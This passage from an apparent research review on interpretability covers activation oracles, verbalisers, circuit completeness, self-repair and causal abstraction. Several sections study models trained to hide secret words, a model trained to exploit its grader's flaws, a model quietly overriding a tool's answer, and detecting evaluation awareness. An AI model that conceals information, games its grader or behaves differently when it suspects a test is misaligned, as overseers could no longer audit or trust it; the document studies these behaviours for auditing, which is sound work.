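|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

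Asking the oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. The best method was to score each candidate word by the probability the oracle assigned to it. This also raised accuracy, because in free text the oracles often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password". But it requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. Measuring agreement among twenty sampled answers requires no list and still gives a usable ranking.

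### Blind spots after fine-tuning

It would be natural to train an oracle on the very model that one wants to inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and trained oracles on the activations of these copies. For models that had learned to give hints, with no other data in the fine-tuning, the rates of naming the exact word were:

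- 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret;
- 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word;
- 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

The oracles trained on a different word serve as a matched control. Training on a model with a secret made oracles worse in general, and training on the same secret made them much worse at reading that word. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

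The information seems to have reached the oracle, because a linear probe could still predict the secret word from the oracle's own activations near its output, well above the one-in-five chance level. The probe might be recognising traces of a particular fine-tuned model instead of the word, a possibility Bersia and Gaintseva raise for their probes on the target models. An intervention gives better evidence, since removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the secret word more than removing it from other layers did. The oracle had apparently learned not to report the word, perhaps because the word was present throughout training and it learned to treat it as background.

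The study covers five words and one base model, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Still, if something is missing from an oracle's description, that is only weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

### Recurring themes and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur in the descriptions of different tokens and using other methods to confirm anything important, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They compared claims about the last token of a passage with descriptions of the nine tokens before it, and claims that recurred were more often true. Looking for recurrence is a sensible rule of thumb, but the repetitions aren't independent because the same verbaliser produces every description, so its biases would recur too.

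The researchers also see an advantage over oracles because nobody asks the verbaliser a leading question. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model had written any, though nobody had asked about it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but not the answers, and they later found such data. This discovery supports their hypothesis much more strongly than any reconstruction score could.

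In another case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. A separate method, which traces the influence of dictionary features on the output, also found a precomputed answer ending in 91.

The successful test closest to the intended use is an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that graded it. The training data included invented documents about these flaws. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any of that data, while auditors with sparse autoencoders could not reliably do so. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the documents too. It could therefore be supplying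 the information itself, a concern that Li and colleagues' reversed test illustrates. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention the grading model's flaws in general, which would be odd if the verbaliser's own knowledge were enough. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check. The source of the clue may not matter much to the auditor, as long as it leads to something that other evidence can confirm.

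Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is missing where people most need it. Nobody can look up whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of evaluation awareness changed as expected. They took descriptions at 50 tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description suggested an evaluation. This flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of evaluation and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

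These results make it likely that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference could be how artificial test prompts look, which the model might register without believing anything about being tested. The original study supports their caution. Its measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation, so the descriptions had apparently picked up the topic of the conversation. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes both how artificial it looks and how likely the model is to suspect a test, so it can't separate the two explanations. Prompts that look artificial but clearly come from a real user, such as a student pasting in an exam question, would separate them better.

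## How much of a computation a circuit accounts for

A verbaliser's text describes one activation at a time, so even a true description reveals little about how the network gets from its input to its answer. A circuit is a proposed explanation of that process, made up of the components that are supposed to produce a behaviour. Researchers then have to find out whether they left out anything that matters.

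The usual criteria for judging a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. In this name-completion task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety later tested name features on the same kind of task.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

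A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry it out. They started from the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards, replacing what one head sends to another with what it would send on a sentence with different names. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

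- Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Previous Token Heads supply information that the Induction Heads need.
- S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer.
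- Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when a researcher disables the Name Movers.

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, or 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 per cent because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one or two positions.

Neither figure covers the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Disabling every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute while the MLPs work normally.

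### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Let $F(M)$ be this average for the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when the heads outside the circuit $C$ are stuck at their mean values. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without them. The criteria are:

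- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness test removes the same set of heads, $K$, from the circuit and from the model. Removing them from the circuit alone would show only that the circuit depends on them, so the test also removes them from the model to see whether anything outside the circuit can do the same job. If the circuit leaves nothing out, both should get worse by the same amount, because the model has no other components that can replace the removed heads. When $K$ is empty, the test reduces to faithfulness.

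In the network with three hidden units, $h_1 = a$, $h_2 = a$ and $h_3 = b$, the score $F$ can be the output on the input with $a = 1$, with excluded units set to zero. The circuit $\{h_1\}$ outputs 1, just like the full network, so it is perfectly faithful. When $K = \{h_1\}$ is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0, but the network still outputs 1 because $h_2$ keeps the sum at 1. This is the largest possible difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

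| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{h_1\}$ | yes | no: $K = \{h_1\}$ gives 0 against 1 | yes |
| $\{h_1, h_2\}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| all three units | yes | yes | no: removing $h_3$ never matters |

The pair $\{h_1, h_2\}$ counts as minimal even though either unit alone would be enough. Removing $h_1$ has no effect while $h_2$ is present, but if $K = \{h_2\}$ is removed first, removing $h_1$ changes the output from 1 to 0. The definition includes $K$ so that a minimal circuit can contain backup units.

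The full model's average logit difference is 3.56 and the IOI circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of it. Every head in the circuit passes the minimality test, though some change the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of the full model's.

Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit and the model stayed close each time. A search that built $K$ one head at a time to maximise the gap then found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's score. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Completeness is a claim about every $K$, so the small gaps in the earlier tests could not prove it, and one set with a large gap is enough to refute it.

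A comparison in the same study shows that faithfulness is weak evidence of completeness. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers differed from the full model's score by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit with all 26 heads. It omitted both heads that promote the answer and heads that suppress it, and the effects of these omissions probably cancelled in part. Removing random sets of heads and whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

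### Other meanings of "completeness"

Many later papers use the word for a different test, in which the researcher removes the whole circuit and checks that performance collapses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M) - m(\varnothing)\,]},$$

where $m$ is the performance measure and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The best score is 0. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a similar ratio. They found 11 neurons in a small language model that reproduce 95 per cent of the probability it gives to "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy. With those neurons set to zero, 20 per cent of the probability remained, so their completeness score is 0.2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) and *Interpreting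 vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also call this property necessity, which is a better name for it.

A circuit can pass the necessity test while leaving out a backup, because necessity covers only the case $K = C$ of the test that Wang and colleagues proposed. Suppose a network computes $s$ and passes it to two parallel units, $r_1$ and $r_2$, either of which can turn the output on. The circuit $\{s, r_1\}$ is faithful. Removing it disables $s$, so the output fails and the circuit gets a perfect necessity score. But removing only $r_1$ stops the circuit, while the network still works through $r_2$. A reader who sees "complete" in a paper therefore needs to check which definition it uses. Both definitions also depend only on the output, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that neither ensures that a circuit reflects the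 model's internal computation.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers by accident. They disabled all the Name Movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had begun to copy the right name.

Researchers now call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated a whole layer of attention heads, and a later layer appeared to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across ordinary training text, not just in artificial tasks, though it was imperfect and noisy.

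Self-repair makes an ablation understate what a component does. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and removing it causes another head to add 2 more than before. The measured drop is then only 1. This is the head's functional influence, since removing it does lower the logit difference by 1, but it is not the size of the head's contribution when the model runs without intervention.

It also matters whether the compensating heads are doing something new. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) found that the IOI heads compensate in different ways. When the Name Movers stop working, the Backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it, while the Negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less. The Negative heads were already suppressing that name, so they compensate without doing anything new.

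Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this standing kind. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons that together carried just over half of the verdict. They called these the core. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. A later component $r$ then contributed approximately

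$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the verdict. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight.

An ordinary ablation compares only two points, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion. Measurements at intermediate strengths can separate the two cases. A straight line fitted at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at $\lambda = 1/2$ and $-1/2$ with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all of them counterweights.

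This is good evidence against a hidden switch in those components, but it isn't a complete theory of self-repair, since three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit. The main experiments covered one task and one answer token, and the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. "Counterweight" also covers two different cases. With $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, a component contributes −1 normally and 1 when $\lambda = 0$, so it opposes the answer until the core's signal weakens. With $\text{own}_r = 3$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes 2 normally and 3 when $\lambda = 0$, so it always supports the answer, but more strongly as the core's signal weakens. The second case is much closer to what people usually mean by a backup.

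A component that responds while the network is running normally is part of the ordinary computation, so a complete circuit has to include it. An account that leaves out components that counteract the others will overestimate the combined effect of the rest.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent for the IOI circuit comes from one procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the measurement with other procedures in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They varied whether they removed whole heads or only the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another sentence, and whether they ablated all token positions or only selected ones. Depending on the combination, the same circuit recovered more than 100 per cent of the logit difference or less than 0 per cent, meaning that it gave the wrong name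 the higher logit.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, the procedure that best matches the original hypothesis, and got an odd result: the median score was well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit does better than the full model, so it must leave out something that lowers the model's performance.

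The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging the logit differences first gives $3/3$, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(200 + 80)/2$, or 140 per cent. The second method can produce a very large percentage when the full model barely prefers either name, and a few IOI prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual prompts.

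Some of these choices also change the question the test answers. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so that the right circuit was known. In one of them, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the test sets its value to zero, because that destroys the position information, but not if the test substitutes the value from another input, because that changes nothing. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the algorithms. For IOI, average values taken from similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next. A researcher who wants to know how the model decides to output a name at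 all would need to remove that information too.

Ahmad and colleagues' scale offers an explanation for part of the disagreement. Setting the core's activation to a value $v$ amounts to choosing the strength

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the activations on a prompt and its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the prompt's. Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner, so $m = 5$. An average value of 5 gives $\lambda = 0$ for both and removes the signal. A value of zero gives $\lambda = 5$ for the true statement, which is the normal signal at five times its strength, and $\lambda = -5$ for the false one, which reverses the signal. A researcher who believed they had deleted the component would have told the rest of the network, very loudly, that both statements were true.

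The choice of replacement value in an ablation doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a few attention heads made it give ordinary sums again in 100 per cent of cases, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each problem. With an effect this large, the choice could make little difference, and accuracy would hide smaller differences that a logit score might reveal.

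Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, in which a researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with mostly zero weights to get small circuits. They reported that even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to pass than average-value ablation. They used the easier test, and described their circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

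### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of attention heads don't show what information the heads pass on. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use interpretable features as nodes instead. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude Haiku 3.5 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

The method first trains transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is easier to read. It doesn't always produce the same output as the original, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt.

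1. They add an error term $e_\ell$ at every layer $\ell$ and token, equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce:
$$\text{MLP}_\ell(x) = \sum_i a_i d_i + e_\ell,$$
where $a_i$ is the activation of a feature and $d_i$ is the direction it writes to at that layer.
2. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every other token, and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps from the original run, and hold them fixed.

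With those parts fixed, each feature affects later ones linearly, so its influence is its activation times a fixed number. The graph shows these influences. The researchers prune the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

The error terms guarantee that the adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however poor the features are, so the match isn't evidence of faithfulness. An arrow from an error term represents an unexplained part of the computation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can also show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so an attribution graph of this kind would miss the central step of the algorithm.

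Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are therefore a selection, so the success rate on a new prompt is likely to be much lower than they suggest.

The best-known example is the Dallas question. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They made the swap in the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate. The result strongly supports one step, from a representation of the state to the choice of capital.

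The swap doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, because it comes after that step. It also doesn't show that Texas is the only route to the answer. The model might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin that adds 1 to the score for "Austin", while the route through Texas adds 3. If the inserted California features add 3 to "Sacramento" instead, the answer changes and the direct association goes undetected. To find it, a researcher could remove the Texas features without inserting anything and check whether the model still prefers "Austin" to other capitals. This would be a completeness test with the Texas features as $K$, although self-repair could complicate the result.

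### Circuits small enough to test exhaustively

Testing every subset is possible if the circuit is small, but circuits in trained language models usually aren't. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, makes them smaller by training the model. His method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the task.
2. Cut the weakest 30 per cent. A cut connection carries the activation from a matched prompt with a different answer.
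3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced model matches the original model's probabilities for the next token.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and the model's perplexity (its average difficulty in predicting text) rises by no more than 5 per cent on a held-out sample. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

He applied this to four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one a leading search method found in the original weights, and the average reduction over all 32 was a factor of 8.1. Without training the adapter, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from better search.

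Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 connections, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. In 11 of them, no smaller subset did the task accurately enough. Seven of the other eight had one to three more connections than needed, and in the eighth the method had kept 12 when 3 were enough. Enumerating the subsets proves these results for the chosen ablation, accuracy threshold and 200 test examples. He also removed pairs of connections in 48 circuits, and every circuit contained a pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, which testing connections one at a time would not have shown.

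These tests show whether a circuit is minimal in a stronger sense than the one Wang and colleagues used, but this kind of minimality can conflict with completeness. In the three-unit network, the complete circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ fails the stronger test because $\{h_1\}$ alone is enough. Any complete circuit that includes a full backup will fail for the same reason. So if a circuit passes, either the model has no such backup or the circuit has left it out. Finding out which would also require removing each subset from the full model. For a circuit of 13 connections, that means 8,192 more runs, which is quite feasible.

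The result for IOI in GPT-2 Small suggests that condensation leaves out backups. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. It keeps all three main Name Movers but drops three of the eight Backup Name Movers, and it includes nothing from the previous-token stage, so Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism. With 58 connections, it was far too large for the exhaustive test. Removing a whole circuit at once is a test that takes less compute. Across the IOI circuits from all eight models, this lowered median accuracy from 99 to 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random connections lowered it only to 98 per cent. These circuits are therefore generally necessary for the task, but they could still be incomplete, as the example with $s$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ shows.

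The retraining also raises the question of which model the circuit describes. Across all runs, the circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples, and its connections were mostly ones that already ranked highly in the original. But two models can give the same answers through different computations. When Senthil Kumar swapped the information that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on, the answer changed as the published algorithm predicts in 93 per cent of cases for the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5 per cent for the unmodified GPT-2 Small. The algorithm evidently describes the condensed circuit better than it describes the original model. Perhaps the original has other routes to the answer that make it less sensitive to the swap, and condensation removed them. If so, someone who wants to know how GPT-2 Small does the task would be studying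 a simplified version of it.

### Using a partial circuit

A faithful but incomplete circuit identifies parts that are enough to produce a behaviour when a stated ablation disables the rest of the model. It's a poor basis for claiming that the model lacks something. A developer who removed the Name Movers to stop GPT-2 Small from completing these sentences would find the ability almost intact. Likewise, if a circuit doesn't use some piece of information, such as a user's nationality, other parts of the model still might.

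Predicting behaviour is a more promising use of circuits, because it doesn't require a complete circuit and anyone can check the predictions. Senthil Kumar used condensed circuits to predict which test examples the original model would get wrong. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original weights. The condensed circuits did better in ten of the 11 combinations of model and task where the comparison was possible. All 11 involved subject-verb agreement or repeating a pattern.

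Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a new failure. If GPT-2 Small finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With a control sentence that mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. The model still favoured the right name on more than three-quarters of the prompts, which duplicate detection alone doesn't explain, and they don't fully understand how it does so.

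## How many causal descriptions fit the same network

Wang and colleagues could predict GPT-2 Small's errors because they had proposed an algorithm for what the parts of their circuit compute. If another algorithm passed the same tests, or the same algorithm passed them when matched to a different part of the network, the evidence would not determine which description is right.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

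Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, recommend it as a foundation for interpretability. They point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and can compute every activation. We lack a description that is faithful to those facts and that a person can follow.

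To test a candidate, a researcher writes down an algorithm with a few variables, such as "are the first two inputs equal?", and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

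where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$ and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. The map $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. A test of this kind always evaluates the algorithm together with its maps, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes explicit, so a good score can be due to either.

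Researchers usually check the requirement with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input $b$, replace the activations $V$ that supposedly carry the variable $v$ with their values on a source input $s$, and do the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = A_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\big],$$

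where $X$ is the set of inputs, $N$ the network and $A$ the algorithm.

The network with three hidden units, $h_1 = a$, $h_2 = a$ and $h_3 = b$, is an example of how the score behaves. The example uses the algorithm "set $v = a$, then output $v$" and the two inputs in the data, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The table gives the network's output after each swap.

| Base, source | Algorithm's output | Swap $h_3$ | Swap $h_1$ | Swap $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
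|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IIA | | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The unit $h_3$ has no effect on the output but still scores 50 per cent, because the output should not change when the base and the source agree. For a yes-or-no output, an IIA of about one half therefore provides no evidence. The pair $\{h_1, h_2\}$ scores 100 per cent, but it would also score 100 per cent for the algorithm "set $v = b$, then output $v$", since $a$ and $b$ are equal on both inputs.

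### Counting the explanations of XOR

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, counts how many descriptions pass such tests. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidates rather than rely on a search that might stop at the first success. They used both of the usual approaches in interpretability research.

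The first route begins with a circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for consistent interpretations of each one. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, to every unit in the circuit. It is consistent if each unit's activations separate into a range for 0 and a range for 1 in the way its gate requires. The team found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

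The second route begins with an algorithm. The researchers wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, then searched all subsets of units for places where the intermediate gates might be. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, across 159 different mappings in total. This count includes only minimal mappings, for which no other perfect mapping assigns values to a larger range of activations.

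Neither approach settled what the network computes or where. In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that having one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

To test whether imperfect training had allowed so many explanations, the researchers trained networks to lower errors. Below a certain error, the number of algorithms that fit fell modestly, but the number of mappings for each algorithm did not. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance also had multiple explanations.

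### Which differences are real conflicts

A large count would matter little if the descriptions all described the same thing, for instance at different levels of detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. The same program can be correctly described as stochastic gradient descent, as the variant called Adam, or as Adam with a particular learning rate. At the most detailed extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

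Méloux and colleagues fix the level of detail and the behaviour to be explained, and call two explanations incompatible if they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition still lets in some harmless differences. For another XOR network, they list every algorithm that fits. Of 56 candidate formulas, four have perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four are

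$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big).$$

By De Morgan's laws, swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both intermediate gates turns one formula into the other, and the mappings put those gates on the same units. The other two formulas form a similar pair. If we count mappings that differ only by such a swap as one, there are six instead of 12. The circuit-first counts already leave out these swaps.

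The six remaining descriptions still differ, partly over which of two units in the first layer carries "$A$ or $B$". They don't necessarily conflict on this point, because both units might carry it. If both do, reporting only one is incomplete, and claiming that it is the only one is wrong.

Some of the interpretations contradict each other. In one circuit from the same network, the output unit has two inputs from the previous layer, $p$ and $q$. The input $p$ is 1 when $A$ and $B$ are equal, and $q$ is 1 unless $A$ and $B$ are both 1. In one interpretation, the output is NOT $p$, and in another it is $q$ AND NOT $p$.

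| $(A, B)$ | $p$ | $q$ | NOT $p$ | $q$ AND NOT $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never occurs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two agree on every input and disagree only about a combination that no input produces. Méloux and colleagues derived their interpretations from activations on ordinary XOR data, which can't be used to distinguish the two. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing both units to activations that count as 0 and reading the output. A stronger test would therefore probably eliminate at least some of the 45,543 interpretations, but we can't tell from the total how many would remain.

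Two descriptions can also appear to conflict only because they divide up the same system differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a circuit that checks whether $a_1 = a_2$, checks whether $a_3 = a_4$, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. A second description has one variable for whether $a_1 = a_2$ and another for the final answer, which is computed from all four inputs and then copied to the output. The values in either description can be calculated from those in the other, so the authors treat the change as a translation.

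The two descriptions are compatible, even though the first equality affects the output in one and not in the other. Changing only the first equality means holding the second equality fixed in the first description, and holding the final answer fixed in the second. These are different interventions on the same network, with different results. A useful rule is therefore to count two descriptions as conflicting only if they predict different outcomes for some fully specified intervention on the network. If no available test distinguishes them, they belong to the same equivalence class.

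### From toy networks to larger ones

Results from a network with six hidden units may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues varied the size of their toy networks to see how the number of explanations changed. With hidden layers of two units, the median network had 38 explanations on the circuit-first route and 8 on the algorithm-first route. With layers of five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network. They also excluded networks in which they had found no valid explanation.

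Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Networks with layers of three units were trained to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected the fall, since a network with more tasks has fewer units to spare for each.

Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks. These differences have opposite effects on the number of circuits that fit, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The criterion for a fit also differs. Many subnetworks can compute XOR correctly because it has only four possible inputs and a one-bit answer, whereas a circuit in a language model has to reproduce graded scores over many prompts. But researchers who study language models accept approximate matches, which lets in more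 candidates.

Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST collection of digit images. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. A full search was infeasible, so they searched only the part after the first layer of three units, using the activations that real images produce at that layer. This part contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can be joined to each of them, so the whole network has at least that many.

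This shows that realistic inputs don't remove the problem. But it's weaker evidence about scale, because the researchers designed the network to end in a part about as small as their XOR networks. All 3,209 circuits can share the same first half, so they needn't be different accounts of how the network recognises a digit. The researchers answer the general objection about scale by saying that anyone who thinks the problem vanishes in large models should show why. That is a fair demand on someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism in a large model, but it doesn't support any estimate of how many mechanisms would fit.

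### Maps that can fit any algorithm
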